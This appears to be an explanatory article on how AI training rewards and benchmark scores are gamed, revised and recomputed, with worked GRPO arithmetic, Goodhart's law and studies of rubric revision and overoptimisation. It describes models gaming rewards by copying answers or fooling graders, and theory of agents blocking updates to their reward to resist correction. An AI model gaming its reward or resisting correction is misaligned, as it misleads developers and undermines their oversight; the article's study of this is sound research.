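# Rewards and evaluation scores in AI training that are revised, gamed or recomputed after the fact

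## How can a reward or a score change after it has been used?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. During part of their training, a program gives each output a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. After training, and often during it, developers and outside testers also run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish the score. Researchers use these scores to compare models, and the public reads them as a record of how fast AI is improving.

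A reward or score can turn out to be wrong because a test program rejects correct answers or a model passes the test without doing the work. Maintainers sometimes repair a benchmark after many models have been scored on it. Economic statistics have long had similar problems, and the best-known rule about them, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy in the 1970s.

### How a reward changes a model

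A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict enormous quantities of text, then adjust them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe how this works. The model receives a task and a set of permitted actions and makes an attempt. A grader, which can be a test program, a human rater or another model, scores the attempt, and the scored attempts are used to update the weights. For a coding task, the developer might supply a software project with a known bug and some tests that currently fail. The grader runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

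The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero in nearly this way. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model's rewards came from rules alone: the answer had to match or the code had to work, and the output had to follow a set format. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a later stage in which a neural network supplied rewards for helpfulness and safety alongside the rules. Rules can't check helpfulness the way they check a sum, so the trained network grades it, and that network makes errors of its own.

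R1's training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), trains a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while the other six fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The update makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to those gaps divided by their spread. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every gap is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. That is why the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time.

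Now suppose that one of the two passing attempts copied its answer from a file that the developer forgot to remove. The grader can't detect the copying, so it gives that attempt the same upward push as the honest one. A grader that caught the copying would have computed an average of 0.125, pushed the honest attempt up by 0.875 and pushed the copied one down by 0.125. The mistake reverses one update and weakens another, and both errors go into the weights.

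### How an evaluation produces a score

An evaluation runs the same loop but stops before the update. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* breaks it into parts. Each task has defined inputs and a test of success. A harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and limits, runs the model. The model usually makes several attempts at each task because its outputs vary from run to run. A grader marks the attempts, and a scoring rule combines the marks into the single number that developers announce.

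Changing only the scoring rule can move a score a long way. A model that succeeds at a task three times in four has a 98% chance of credit if at least one of three attempts must work, but a 42% chance if all three must work. Both rules are reasonable, because a programmer may need only one working answer, while a customer-service system has to be right every time.

The harness affects scores about as much. In an article on why benchmark scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold (the part of the harness that operates the model and gives it tools) changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from real software projects, by up to 11%. Kimi K2 Thinking's score changed by up to 15%. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. Depending on how those models would have done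 on the other 23, the full score could fall anywhere in a range of 4.6 percentage points.

Scores also vary by chance. Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions, with various prompts and settings, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The test is too small for that gap to be statistically significant, and the scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the setup the same. A published score depends on the model, harness, grader and scoring rule, and it can change while the model's weights stay the same.

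### When a score starts to shape the model

A reward changes a model's weights. An evaluation score, even a wrong one, affects the model only if developers act on it, which they often do. They save checkpoints, copies of the model at particular points in its training, and may keep whichever scores best. They may also tailor the harness to the model, which in Epoch AI's view risks tuning to the test. Or they may train on the tasks themselves, since a task with a grader can be used for evaluation or training. One employee of a company that builds such tasks told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one. Anthropic's engineers recommend evaluations with low initial pass rates because they give a team "a hill to climb".

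Goodhart's law is the usual name for a measure's tendency to become less reliable once it is used as a target. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply, and each picked the measure of money that had tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. That year Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he writes that he meant this as a throwaway line. The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper about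 audits of British universities.

Goodhart's law doesn't explain much about why a measure becomes unreliable once it is used as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, the simplest of which is noise. If a score reflects both ability and luck, picking the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 100 tasks, and each checkpoint would solve 60% in the long run. Chance alone gives each score a typical error of about five points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score 67 or 68% on average. Publishing that score would overstate the checkpoint's ability by seven or eight points on average, even if the developer had no intention of cheating.

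Their other mechanisms involve more than chance. A relationship that held over the ordinary range can fail at the extremes, as when a wind gauge misreads gales beyond its design limits. The attempt at control can also break the relationship. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines policymakers who notice that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, and who restrict ring sales to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying. Finally, someone with different aims can deliberately manipulate the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

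### Gaming, revision and recomputation

People often run three different events together when they talk about a score that "changed" or "didn't hold up".

Gaming means raising a reward or score without improving the quality it stands for. Both models and developers can do this, and when a model does it, it is also called reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, points out that most measures in machine learning are proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code. One simulated robot claw earned its reward by hovering in front of a ball, which made a human observer think it had grabbed the ball. Gaming doesn't require intent, and Rogero notes that simple early systems found such tricks more or less by accident.

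Finding a loophole isn't enough to count as gaming, though. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, asked to book a flight in a benchmark of customer-service tasks, found a gap in the airline's policy that gave the simulated customer a better result than the expected solution. The grader marked it as a failure. The score went down while the quality, at least in Anthropic's judgement, went up, which is the reverse of gaming and a fault in the measure.

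Revision means changing a measure's data, tasks, rules or method after people have issued or used scores from it. Somebody might delete a broken task, loosen a grader that requires too many decimal places, or replace the harness. A revision can raise or lower scores, and it can happen when nobody has gamed the measure. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, then 95% after Anthropic fixed faults in the grading and tasks and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold. Because the new score reflects both changes, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the repairs alone.

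Recomputation means applying a revised measure to results already on record. People often revise a measure without taking this step. For example, the maintainers of a benchmark can release a corrected version and score new models on it without rescoring the old ones. A chart that combines the old and new scores then mixes two measures. If the revision rewrites the tasks themselves, recomputation is impossible because the old attempts answered different questions. Testers then have to run the old models again, if they still can.

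Gaming doesn't lead to revision by itself either. A copied answer passes the tests like any other, so the score looks ordinary and can stand indefinitely unless somebody reads the transcript, the full record of what the model did.

### One score, corrected twice

An invented case shows how the three fit together. A model attempts 100 coding tasks and passes 60. Later the maintainers find that ten tasks were impossible because their tests rejected every correct solution. The model had failed all ten, so the maintainers delete them and recompute the score. Then someone reading the transcripts finds that the model copied six of its passing solutions from a later version of the software project, which contained the real fix (Barber and Denain's interviewees describe this trick). The maintainers now count those six as failures.

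| Stage | Passes | Tasks that count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | 60 | 100 | 60.0% |
| After deleting ten broken tasks | 60 | 90 | 66.7% |
| After rejecting six copied answers | 54 | 90 | 60.0% |

The score is 60% both before and after the corrections. The first 60% counted ten impossible tasks as failures and six copied answers as passes. The corrected 60% is the 54 of 90 workable tasks that the model solved by itself. The score stays the same because the broken tasks were a tenth of all tasks and the copies were a tenth of all passes. In general, if *s* is the first score, *b* the share of tasks that were broken (and failed) and *g* the share of passes that were gamed, the corrected score is *s* × (1 − *g*) / (1 − *b*), which equals *s* whenever *g* and *b* are equal.

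The order of discovery also affects the score changes the public sees, even when the model stays the same. In the order shown, the score rose by 6.7 points and then fell by the same amount. If the copies had been found before the broken tasks, it would have dropped to 54% and then recovered to 60%.

Counting a copied answer as a failure is also a choice, since the model might have solved some of those six tasks if it hadn't been able to copy. Dropping them would give 54 of 84, or 64.3%. Only a new run without access to the later versions could show how many of the six it can solve without copying.

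A second model passed 62 of the original 100 tasks, also failed the ten broken ones and copied nothing. It leads the copying model by 62% to 60% on the first version of the benchmark, by 68.9% to 66.7% once the broken tasks are removed, and by 68.9% to 60.0% once the copies are rejected too. But if the maintainers delete the broken tasks and recompute only the copying model's score, that weaker model appears to lead by 66.7% to 62%. Although both figures are calculated correctly, they come from different versions of the benchmark.

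Recomputing a score without its broken tasks requires a saved result for each task. If only the total of 60 out of 100 was saved, there is no way to tell how many of the ten broken tasks the model passed, and its score on the remaining 90 could be anywhere from 55.6% to 66.7%.

The errors no longer cancel if the same 100 tasks are used for training and the numbers are rewards. Every attempt at a broken task fails, so all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. The developer loses some computing time, about $2,400 per task by an estimate that Barber and Denain quote from Mechanize, a company in this field. But each copied answer that beat a failed attempt pushed the weights towards copying. Rogero calls it "almost tautologically true" that training strengthens cheating that succeeds. Benchmark maintainers who have the records can correct a table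 of scores in an afternoon, but a developer who corrects the six rewards still has a model that learned from the old ones, and must repair it or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

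## What happens to a model when its training reward is corrected later?

Correcting a reward in the training log does not change the model's weights, which still reflect the update made with the wrong reward and every later update that built on it. How hard these updates are to undo depends largely on how long training ran before anyone noticed the error.

### A model with two choices

In a simplified example, a model can answer a coding task in only two ways. Action A is an honest attempt that passes the tests 60% of the time, so it earns an average reward of 0.6. Action B is an exploit that always passes and earns 1. The model has a raw score, called a logit, for each action. If the logits for A and B are *a* and *b*, the model chooses B with probability *p* = exp(*b*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

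GRPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods, which sample an action and then raise its probability in proportion to its reward. Write *r*(A) and *r*(B) for the two rewards, and take a step size of 1. The model samples B with probability *p*, and each time B's logit rises by (1 − *p*) × *r*(B). It samples A with probability 1 − *p*, and each time B's logit falls by *p* × *r*(A). The average change in B's logit is therefore

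*p*(1 − *p*) × (*r*(B) − *r*(A))

and A's logit moves the same distance the other way.

| Probability of the exploit | *p*(1 − *p*) | Step while B earns 1 | Step after B is corrected to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | +0.100 | −0.150 |
| 90% | 0.09 | +0.036 | −0.054 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | +0.004 | −0.006 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | +0.0004 | −0.0006 |

When the model is equally likely to choose either action, the first training step adds 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 to the logit of B, the exploit. Suppose the developer notices the exploit only once the model uses it 99% of the time, and then corrects B's reward to 0. The honest action now has the higher reward, by a wider margin than B had before, but the first corrective step changes B's logit by only −0.006. The factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of choosing B, has shrunk about 25-fold because the model rarely tries the honest action, so training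 has little to compare the exploit with.

The model needs about 135 steps to go from 50% to 99%. Returning to 50% takes about 90 steps, including roughly 80 to get from 99% down to 90%, so a working correction can look for a long time as if it has failed. In this example the return always takes about two-thirds as many steps as the rise (the mistaken gap was 0.4 and the corrected one is 0.6), so it takes longer the later the correction comes. If the developer had noticed only at 99.9%, the return would have taken about 850 steps.

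Those figures are averages over an unlimited number of attempts, but a real run makes only a few per task. When the model uses the exploit 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain only exploits. After the correction these attempts all earn 0, and GRPO doesn't update the model when every reward in a group is equal. The model therefore learns only from the other 8% of groups, where a lone honest attempt gets a strong push. At 99.99%, only one attempt in 10,000 is honest.

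A real model uses the same weights for all its tasks, so correcting the reward on one task might discourage the exploit on others or leave it unchanged. A model with only two actions, one logit for honesty and another for cheating, is too simple to show which would happen.

### Repairing the weights

The cleanest repair is to go back to a checkpoint from before the mistake and train again on the corrected reward. In the two-action example, a model that restarts with equal odds for both actions gets the exploit down to 1% in about 90 steps, compared with about 180 for a model that continues from 99%. In a real run, restarting discards everything useful the model learned after the checkpoint, and the developer pays for that computing twice. The developer also needs a checkpoint that was saved early enough and must know when the mistake began, which is hard to tell if the reward was wrong on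 a few tasks out of thousands.

*G-CAST* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine for correcting the training reward of a purchasing agent on Alibaba's wholesale platform. Over four periods the agent went from 4 tools to 23, and a reward written for the early version could miss misuse of the new tools or penalise correct use of them. When a reliability check flags a possible reward error, training stops. The system proposes a repaired reward, tests it on the cases that exposed the fault and on cases the old reward had judged correctly, and then uses it to rescore stored attempts. It then trains a new candidate model from the last accepted checkpoint, which stays unchanged. If the candidate does badly on either the new tasks or the old ones, the previous model and reward both stay in place.

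The checkpoint rule limits the damage from a bad reward to one round of training, provided the check catches the error in that round. An error that the check misses ends up in the accepted checkpoint, from which the next round starts. Yu and colleagues report that their system got better results than a strong automated training system without these controls, measured with one fixed version of the reward. That comparison doesn't show how much the checkpoint rule contributed.

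Continuing training with the corrected reward requires no extra work up front and keeps what the model learned honestly, but it is limited by the shortage of honest attempts. G-CAST partly avoids this shortage by attempting each task eight times and sorting the tasks by the results. It uses reinforcement learning on tasks with a mix of good and bad attempts. When all eight attempts fall short, it uses supervised training on a verified answer, if one exists.

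Supervised training raises the probability of a given answer directly, so it works even when the model would almost never produce that answer. In the two-action example, when the exploit has a 99% probability, one supervised step on the honest action moves the exploit's logit by −0.99, more than 160 times as far as the reward-based step. But someone has to supply the right answer, and developers often use reinforcement learning because answers are easier to check than to write.

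### Rescoring stored attempts

The third repair, which comes from robotics, changes the rewards on attempts that the developer has already saved. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained simulated robots with the help of a teacher who picked the better of two short clips at a time. A neural network called a reward model learned from those choices and then scored everything else the robots did. Each new batch of choices changed the reward model, which left all the stored scores out of date.

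The stale scores mattered because Lee and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm, which learns from stored experience, including that of earlier versions of the robot's policy. Old scores would have kept affecting training, so the team rescored all the stored experience every time the reward model changed. Earlier work on learning from human preferences had used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh behaviour. These cope better with a changing reward but need much more data.

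The robot needs further training after rescoring, because the algorithm also trains a network to estimate the long-run reward from each action, and that network learned its estimates from the old scores. The new scores give it correct targets, and further training moves its estimates towards them.

GRPO is an on-policy method, so rescoring helps it less. Suppose the developer has rescored stored attempts from when the model used the exploit half the time, and the model now uses it 99% of the time. To train on the stored attempts, the program must weight each one by how likely the current model is to make it, relative to the earlier model. The weight is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for an honest attempt and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for an exploit. The average update is −0.006, the same as with fresh attempts, but the updates are steadier. The honest half of the stored attempts contribute about −0.012 each,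 whereas fresh sampling gives −0.59 once in a hundred attempts and nothing the rest of the time.

Whether old attempts can be reused depends on what the correction changed. In *AdaptEvo*, a study of content moderation, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) rescore the saved attempts if only the grading has changed. If the change affects the guidance that the model reads, they run the model again, because the new guidance might have led it to look up different evidence or use different tools. Yu and colleagues similarly note that attempts from before a tool existed contain little or no evidence about its use.

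### Graders that developers revise during training

Some researchers now revise the grader on purpose as a regular part of training. They mostly do this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second language model, the judge, uses to mark open-ended answers. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises rubrics because judges award points for things the answer doesn't contain. In the paper's test, a stronger model deleted the content that a criterion required, and the judge then marked the answer again. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the criterion 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70% of the time. Withdrawing a single such award can change whether GRPO training makes an answer more or less likely.

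One method trains the model for a stage with the rubric fixed, then pauses to revise the rubric based on the model's answers. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model fails more often, and it clarifies ambiguous criteria, for example by replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". It adopts a new wording only if the wording brings the judge's verdicts on held-out answers closer to a reference panel's, and if a separate review finds that the requirement still means the same thing.

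On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, training changed 4,727 of the 10,448 criteria (45.2%) at least once. On a set of dental X-ray tasks, it changed 60.6%.

The most useful experiment for the question of correction came afterwards. Fan and Yoon took the finished rubric and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on it. If the final rubric were simply the right reward, the fresh copy should have done about as well as the model that lived through the revisions. It didn't come close:

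| Training of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | HealthBench-Hard accuracy | Dental X-ray score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO with an unrevised judge | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Rubric revised during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

The final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the gain on the first test and 20.7% on the second, and on both it did worse than plain GRPO with the unrevised judge. Fan and Yoon suggest that requirements which matter late in training send a different signal when they apply from the start. That seems plausible, because the rubric's weights had shifted towards the trained model's remaining mistakes, and a fresh model makes different ones. The result is a warning about the checkpoint repair, because a correction fitted to a late version of a model may not suit an early one. Each figure comes from a single training run,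 and some of these differences are under two points, so the exact ordering could change in a second run.

Wan and colleagues revised a rubric for a different reason. Their model decides whether social media posts break the rules. Its reward combines an outcome reward, which measures agreement with a human reviewer's label, and a process reward, for which a judge scores how well the model gathered evidence and applied the rules. In one diagnostic run of 60 training steps, the average process reward rose from 0.936 in the first 12 steps to 0.981 in the last 12, while the outcome reward fell from 0.569 to 0.455. In a second run, with a simplified rubric and another judge, Kimi-K3, the process reward again rose while the outcome reward fell. Both rewards rose in a third run, also with Kimi-K3 as judge.

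These curves show that a judge's scores can get close to the ceiling while a second measure of the same behaviour gets worse. Near the ceiling, GRPO has little left to learn from. The three runs started from different models and used different rubrics, and Wan and colleagues say that the curves don't isolate a cause. The curves also predate the rubric revision, so they are a reason to revise the rubric but not evidence that revising it works.

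The researchers therefore had a model score 19 candidate checks on saved attempts and looked for checks that almost every attempt passed. They tightened three checks and continued training. Accuracy at picking the exact label rose 2.8 points, from 59.1% to 61.9%, on test posts from the training period and 0.9 points on posts from a later period. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the revised rubric and how much from the extra training, because there was no run with the extra training alone.

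The later test posts come closer to a direct test of a reward whose basis has changed, because the platform's moderation rules changed between the two periods. A model trained with ordinary GRPO on the reviewers' labels did better than the untrained model on posts from the period it was trained on (54.4% against 53.9%), but worse on the later posts (51.9% against 53.3%). Its accuracy on the later posts peaked early, then fell by 2.6 points between step 10 and step 60 while its average training reward rose.

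Habits the model had learned under the old labels seem to have interfered with its use of the new rules, even though its instructions included them. Other explanations are possible. The later test set also included new categories of post, human reviewers had disagreed on 20.9% of the training labels, and the study reports one run per method.

### Judges whose strictness drifts

A grader can also change without anyone revising it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to show a person wearing a chosen garment. In one of the reward designs they compared, GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, wrote a rubric for each pair of photos and marked each item pass or fail. It marked 11% of items as failed in the first five steps, 14% over the next fourteen, 3% around step 40, 15% at step 60 and 19% by the end of the run.

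Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the same judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality, but their own figures make that less certain. They also measured quality with a separate error count, in which lower is better. On photos of garments laid flat, the count for this reward design reached its best value of 5.06 at step 40 and was about 5.6 by step 60. The images did get worse, so at least some of the extra failures were probably deserved. A cleaner test would run one fixed set of images through the judge at the start, middle and end of the run. The researchers also mention a risk to their results from judges that run on a company's servers, which can change when the company updates them.

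How much a drifting judge harms a model depends on the training method. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so if the judge lowers every score in a group by 0.1, the average also drops by 0.1 and the update stays the same. Drift does harm when the judge becomes stricter about one kind of answer than another, or changes partway through a group.

In the same study, replacing GPT-5 with an open model as the judge in the final evaluation lowered the four methods' average rubric scores from between 0.81 and 0.88 to between 0.09 and 0.11, but their ranking stayed the same. A developer watching only the average reward during a run would have mistaken such a drop for a collapse. An off-policy method that kept its old scores would be less protected from such a shift, because it would learn from old and new rewards together. PEBBLE avoids this by rescoring all its stored experience.

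### Rewards that arrive late

Sometimes the true reward doesn't exist yet when the model is updated, as in forecasting. Suppose a model estimates the chance that economic growth in a quarter will exceed 2%, and its reward is 1 minus the squared distance between its forecast and the outcome (1 if growth exceeds 2%, 0 if not). The model forecasts 80% in one attempt and 30% in another. The statistical office first reports growth of 2.1%, so the two forecasts earn 0.96 and 0.51. A few months later it revises the figure to 1.9%, and the rewards should have been 0.36 and 0.91. The update based on the first figure pushed the model towards the 80% forecast, which turned out to be worse.

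The developer can wait for the final figure, but by then the model will have changed, and the stored attempts will need the same reweighting as any other old data. Training on past questions with settled answers avoids the wait, but the model's training text may already contain those answers. The developer can also train on the first estimate, but the model will then learn to predict that estimate rather than the final figure.

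The harm from training on first estimates depends on how they are later revised. If a random 10% of outcomes flip between the first estimate and the final one, an event with a true 90% chance will come out positive in the first estimate only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that learned perfectly from first estimates would predict 82%, and its forecasts in general would be slightly underconfident. Revisions that lean one way do more harm, since they teach the model a consistent bias. A developer can at least fix the target by writing the publication date into the question, as in "the growth figure that the office publishes on 30 April". The reward then never needs correcting, although the model is still learning to predict the April figure rather than growth itself.

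Experiments that train a language model on outcomes, revise those outcomes and measure the damage are hard to find. The closest work is PEBBLE, in which a teacher's preferences arrived after the robot had acted and changed the scores of everything it had done before. However, PEBBLE's robots could practise in simulation between batches of preferences, while a forecaster has to wait for the economy to produce new outcomes.

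### Can a model gain by influencing the revision?

If rewards change over time, a capable system might get more reward by influencing how they change than by doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this possibility mathematically. It defines "reward tampering" as an agent (any system that acts to maximise reward) improperly influencing the process that produces its reward. That process includes the program that computes the reward, the information the program works from and the human feedback that updates it. The term excludes gaming a reward without influencing that process.

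A goal is instrumental if the agent can achieve it and doing so would raise its reward. Researchers can look for such goals by drawing a diagram of cause and effect. If no path of arrows runs from the agent's decisions through the reward function to the agent's objective, the agent has nothing to gain by changing the reward function. A path shows only that such an incentive may exist.

Their running example is a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. In a version with invented numbers, the robot's current reward is 1 for each rock, and the designers are about to send an update that changes it to 1 for each diamond and nothing for rocks. In the time left, the robot can deliver five rocks or three diamonds. Blocking the update would take enough time that it could deliver one fewer rock.

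| How the robot plans | Value of accepting the update | Value of blocking it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the rewards it will actually receive | 3 | 4 | Block |
| Judges by today's reward and expects to chase diamonds after the update | 0 | 4 | Block |
| Judges by today's reward and plans as if it will go on chasing rocks | 5 | 4 | Accept |

The first robot is the standard kind in reinforcement learning. It blocks the update only because diamonds would earn it less reward. If it could deliver six diamonds, it would accept the update, and if it could write the update itself, it would choose one that gives it even more reward, regardless of what the designers intended.

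The other two follow what Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent always judges future events by its current reward function. It therefore has no reason to install a more generous function, since the higher rewards would not count under the current one. But an agent that foresees its own change of behaviour still has a reason to resist correction. The researchers call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency, the conflict between what the agent aims at now and what it will aim at later. The last robot, which is "TI-ignoring", accepts the update and then collects diamonds, as its designers wanted. It has no reason to interfere with the update in either direction, although it could still break something by accident.

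Rescoring the whole store, as PEBBLE does, comes close to the TI-ignoring rule. The robot's estimates of long-run reward always use the latest reward model, as if that model would never change. Without rescoring, if the reward model changed to give higher rewards, the store would contain higher rewards from that point on, and the algorithm could learn to value whatever actions came just before the change.

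### How far the theory applies to language models

The analysis assumes online learning, in which the agent learns while acting in the environment that computes its rewards. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to systems that collect data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work. Language models are mostly of the second kind. They attempt tasks in a training environment, the program updates the weights, and the public version usually stays fixed until the next release. G-CAST falls somewhere between the two because it turns each day's customer requests into training data for the next model.

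The bigger difference is that the agents in the theory plan over all their future rewards, while GRPO credits an attempt only with its own score, compared with other attempts at the same task. Suppose one of eight answers happens to persuade the developers to loosen the rubric next week. All eight got their scores from this week's rubric, so the persuasive answer gains no advantage over the rest, and any higher scores from the looser rubric go to other attempts. The update rule therefore doesn't reward the model for influencing the revision. In practice this resembles the TI-ignoring agent, but only because GRPO has no term for future changes to the reward function.

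A model can also influence its reward without planning to. When people's choices between answers train a reward model, an answer that misleads the rater wins the comparison. The reward model then learns to score misleading answers highly, and the next update makes them more common. Revising a rubric can create a milder version of this loop. Fan and Yoon revise their rubric by looking at the model's own answers, and they recognise that this risks moving the rubric towards whatever the model already does. The panel's verdicts and the check on meaning are meant to prevent this drift, and would catch it whatever its cause, as long as the panel's standards don't change.

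Everitt and colleagues study what the training objective gives an agent reason to do, but they set aside whether the trained system might pursue aims of its own. A language model learns from text that includes accounts of how developers train and correct language models, and it might plan around a future correction even though GRPO never rewarded it for doing so. A better reward function, or a training rule that ignores future changes to the reward function, wouldn't rule this out.

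## How do models learn to game a reward during training?

A model can learn to game a reward only if the reward sometimes ranks a worse answer above a better one. The reward used in training is a proxy for the true reward, which is whatever the developers actually want. Work from 2022 shows that nearly every proxy misranks some pair of behaviours. Most of the evidence on whether training finds and exploits these misrankings comes from 2025 and 2026.

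### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Write *J*(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

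Moving from one policy, π, to another, π′, can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the set of policies contains no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, and the two rewards are called "unhackable".

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Why |
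|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Each extra point on the proxy is a clean room, worth at least as much as the kitchen |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the bedroom plus kitchen on the proxy, but is worth 1 against 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic plus bedroom beats the kitchen on the proxy, but is worth 2.5 against 3 |

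Leaving things out of the reward is harmless here as long as their combined value is no greater than the value of any single thing the reward includes.

Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 on both the proxy (1, 1, 0) and the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The worse policy scores higher on the proxy, so the proxy in the top row is now hackable too.

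Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. They prove that, across all policies, including those that act at random, this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so when two rewards use different weights, a slight change in the policy's probabilities can almost always raise one value and lower the other. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help. Considering only a finite list of policies does, but that restriction doesn't fit a language model, which can assign any probabilities to its possible answers.

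Narrow rewards are vulnerable to gaming because they omit things that matter. A reward for passing tests, for example, doesn't measure whether the code is readable and secure, or whether the model edited the tests. Skalse and colleagues see a tension between using rewards to specify narrow tasks and getting AI systems to respect human values. They suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to maximise.

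The definition is very strict, though, as they admit. A proxy counts as hackable if any harmful change exists, however small the harm and whether or not training would ever make that change. A proxy that could leave the owner with a slightly dusty attic is as hackable as one that could lead to the loss of the house. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues that they cite, optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

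*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of a hackable proxy reward that fits language models better. It starts from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

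Suppose the two-action model from the previous section starts out using the exploit 1% of the time, and that passing the tests this way does not solve the task. The model solves 59.4% of tasks, and the test results are correct for 99% of its attempts, so a developer who checked the tests against its answers would find them nearly perfect. But the policy that maximises the reward uses the exploit every time, so it passes every test and solves no tasks.

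### The overoptimisation law of 2022

If most proxies can be gamed, developers will want to know how far they can safely optimise against one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried to answer this for reward models trained on people's choices. Asking people to judge the results at every stage would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights). This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90% of which were used to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a small language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score its answers.

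They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. The other method was reinforcement learning. To compare the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved from those of the starting model. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gold score *R* followed

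best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is 0 for the starting model and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The coefficient α is the gain in real quality per unit of distance before overoptimisation sets in, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks. Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

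Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-*n* peaks at 1.0 when it picks from about 150 answers. The gold score falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, while the proxy score keeps rising throughout.

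Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to *n* = 60,000 and found that it still held. A known flaw of the other formula is that its slope is infinite at the start, which is impossible in a real training run.

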